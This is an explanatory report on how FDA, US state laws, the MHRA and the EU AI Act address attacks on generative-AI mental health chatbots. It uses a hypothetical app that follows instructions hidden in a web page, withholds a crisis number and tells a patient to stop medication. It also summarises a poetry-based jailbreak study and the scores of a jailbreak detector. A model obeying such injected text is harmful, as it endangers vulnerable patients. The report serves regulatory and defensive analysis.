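On 6 November 2025, FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. None of the AI-enabled devices FDA had authorised used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). That was still true in September 2026, when FDA's device list had 1,614 entries, Moen reports in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026). FDA also made a broader claim to the committee, that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled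 devices it had authorised were for mental health, but this depends on what counts as mental health. FDA's paper includes autism among mental illnesses, and its device list includes six AI aids for diagnosing autism, according to Moen (2026) in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, an article on a mental health app company's website.

The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. Members thought it could widen access to therapy but worried about missed warning signs, unsafe advice and dependence. They thought selling it without a prescription would be much riskier, and letting it diagnose and treat several conditions by itself would be riskiest.

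The meeting's main papers barely mention deliberate attacks. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists hallucination, drift (a decline in accuracy as conditions change) and bias as weaknesses. FDA's longer summary adds privacy and misuse, but neither summary mentions jailbreaks, prompt injection or poisoning. The briefing paper mentions "robustness against cybersecurity threats" only in an appendix about the previous year's meeting. A speaker may have raised the subject at the meeting without the summaries including it.

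Some of the committee's ideas would still help against an attack. For example, members discussed a button to connect users to emergency services with one tap. If the app maker builds the button into the app's ordinary software, it would remain available even if hidden text in a web page made the model leave out a phone number.

Committee member Melissa Clarkson asked who would be responsible when such a device caused harm. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, said it should mainly be the developer, though misuse by others complicates this. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said liability usually falls on whoever deploys a tool, because technology companies have no equivalent of medical malpractice arrangements. In the man's case, the clinic could be held responsible for a page it had never seen and a retrieval system it didn't control.

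### What FDA has done since

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The paper is not guidance and does not change any policy, according to the FDA's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, says the FDA's paper proposes ten tests. One would check whether a device stays within its intended role over long conversations and under adversarial prompting, prompt injection and emotional manipulation. A device could also fail for refusing too much, which would discourage makers from passing the attack tests with a chatbot that turns away everyone who mentions suicide.

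Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would have to test the finished product and could not rely on the model developer's results. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that retrieval and guardrails can change how a device performs. Testing the whole product could therefore reveal that the man's app follows instructions hidden in web pages, which testing the model alone might not show.

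Under the same proposal, model developers could give FDA confidential information about their models but would not be required to. If a developer updated the model behind the man's app and made it easier to manipulate, the app maker would have to discover this and respond.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Some of that monitoring may require new legal powers, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). A device maker that monitors real conversations could catch an attack that nobody had thought to test for, but only after it had reached patients. Covington points out that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices, so it doesn't settle whether any of this would apply to the man's app.

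UpDoc's diabetes app, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, shows one way developers are already limiting what a manipulated model can do. A language model talks to patients, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. An attacker who misled the model might still confuse a patient, but couldn't change the calculation by persuasion alone. Talking therapy has no equivalent calculation to protect, because the treatment is the conversation itself.

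The second product, Unpacked, provides talking therapy by telephone to Medicare patients with depression. The FDA has not authorised it. Its maker, Limbic, sells it under TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets companies collect evidence while a device is in use, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). Clinicians supervise every patient, and the service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or eating disorders.

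Unpacked has a detector for jailbreaks and off-topic conversation, with a dataset of 546 messages and an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged messages that deserved a flag, with recall R, the share of messages deserving a flag that the detector caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The detector missed at most 28% of the messages it should have flagged. An F1 of 0.84 with a perfect precision of 1 gives a recall of 0.84 / (2 − 0.84), or about 72%, and any lower precision implies a higher recall. By the same calculation, the detector for suicidal thoughts and risk of abuse, with an F1 of 0.69, could have missed up to 47%. Innolitics notes that the dataset sizes appear to include messages used for tuning as well as testing, so each score may be based on fewer messages than the total. Limbic also has other checks and human supervisors, so these are not failure rates for the whole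 service.

### State laws and the duty to respond to a crisis

States have moved faster than FDA, and their laws can apply to apps that are not medical devices. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

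Neither law makes an exception for a chatbot that an outsider has manipulated, so the duty to respond still applies when the man types that he wants to die. But both laws require a protocol rather than a guaranteed result, so a single missed referral may not prove that the operator broke the law.

The operator's liability would then depend largely on how it had built the protocol. If the protocol was only a line in the system prompt, the planted text could override it, and the operator would struggle to argue that it had made a reasonable effort against a well-known kind of attack. An operator with a separate classifier and a fixed crisis banner would have a better defence even if both had failed once. This is an inference from the wording of the laws, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

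The same reasoning applies when a user jailbreaks their own chatbot. If someone expresses suicidal thoughts and then says the question is for a novel, the operator already has a duty to refer them to help. Neither law clearly settles whether a user's deception reduces that duty, a question that also matters in the families' pending lawsuits.

The referral duties leave a large gap because they begin only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They wouldn't have helped when the chatbot told the man to stop taking his tablets. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many conversations an outsider had altered.

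Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administrative work but can't let it communicate with clients as a therapist. If the man's clinic were in Illinois and had prescribed the app as his therapy, the clinic might have broken the law before any attack. Nevada has similar restrictions, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In 2026, Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws with crisis protocols, due to take effect in January 2027.

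### The United Kingdom

If the man lived in Britain, the regulator would be the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under its 2025 guidance, whether a digital mental health product is a medical device depends on what the maker intends it to do and how complex its functions are. An app that uses AI to tailor treatment for depression would probably be a medical device, while a digital version of a self-help leaflet probably would not.

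The MHRA classifies medical devices by risk. Many software devices are currently in Class I, the lowest risk class, where manufacturers usually declare for themselves that their devices meet the requirements. An app could therefore be a medical device in Britain even if no outside body has checked how it handles planted text.

Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died or unexpectedly become seriously ill. If the man or his doctor suspected the app, either could also report it through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which takes reports from the public about medicines and devices.

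British and American regulators are both looking for rules better suited to generative AI, and their officials discussed these efforts at an October 2026 conference, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty to resist attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against outsiders who try to alter their output. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause errors. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but its wording seems broad enough to cover such attacks, such as an instruction hidden in a web page.

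The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to few of the chatbots that people use for mental health support. An app that treats depression is usually a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU device law, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A wellness app or general assistant usually isn't high-risk.

As of December 2026, the duty in Article 15 also doesn't yet bind makers of AI medical devices. The AI Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Commission has separately proposed changes to device law that would stop the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

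Other EU duties already apply. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, and that ban could apply to a hostile operator. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. US device law does not cover model developers.

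The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to most connected software sold in the EU but excludes medical devices, might also cover the man's app. Since September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a weakness in their product. A wellness app maker who discovered the planted page might have to report the attack even though Article 15 does not apply to the app.

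### How researchers disclose weaknesses

When researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Tenable and Rehberger's reports on ChatGPT's memory describe flaws of this kind. Section 524B requires the maker of an authorised device to have a plan that provides for such reports, but a wellness app may not have an address where researchers can send them.

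Jailbreaks are harder to disclose safely, because a developer can block one wording while thousands of similar ones still work. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti and colleagues reported that harmful requests rewritten as poems got past the safeguards of many leading models. Their 20 handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models. The researchers withheld these poems and printed a harmless one with a similar structure.

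Withholding the poems makes the attack harder to copy, but also makes the 62% figure harder to check. Stamatis and colleagues could show that newer models resisted Schoene and Canca's scripts only because they had the scripts. For material about suicide, a reasonable compromise is to publish the method and results, and share the exact prompts with developers and with researchers who can show why they need them. Sharing needs rules too, because developers could otherwise train their models on those few prompts and make them appear safer than they are.

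### Would stricter rules protect people?

Several speakers at the November 2025 meeting wanted FDA to regulate support chatbots more strictly. Diana Zuckerman, of the National Center for Health Research, argued that distinguishing wellness from treatment protects nobody, because a user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She wanted randomised trials before approval. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, also wanted rigorous trials, but warned that a company might use FDA's authorisation as a legal defence when injured users sued.

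For attacks, the best argument for device rules is that they require the maker of an authorised device to look for weaknesses, fix them and report injuries. A wellness app could give the man the same planted advice without its maker having any duty to FDA.

The argument against strict rules is that people will use something else. Jacobson warned against prescription-only rules that cover one diagnosis at a time, because so many people already use unregulated language models. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that existing rules are enough for low-risk wellness products. Slingshot would benefit from that conclusion, but the concern about access is real. Most of the Essen patients who named a chatbot had used ChatGPT. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also warns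 that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Whether stricter rules would backfire depends on how many people leave and how much riskier their new chatbot is. Let a be the risk of harm from a purpose-built app before the rules, b the lower risk afterwards, g the risk from a general assistant and s the share of users who switch. The rules reduce total harm if

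(1 − s)(a − b) > s(g − a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules cut the app's risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that the assistant's risk is 3 in 1,000. The rules reduce harm as long as fewer than half the users switch. If the assistant is no riskier than the app was before the rules, the rules can't increase harm by this measure, however many users switch. The formula ignores people who give up on support and anyone who loses an app that was helping them. Nobody seems to have measured how many users would switch.

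Legislators could reduce the incentive to switch by applying the same basic duties to general assistants. California's law already does this to some extent, because it defines companion chatbots partly by what they can do, such as meeting a user's social needs over many conversations. Depending on how courts read that definition, an assistant not sold as a companion could still have to refer the man to a crisis line.
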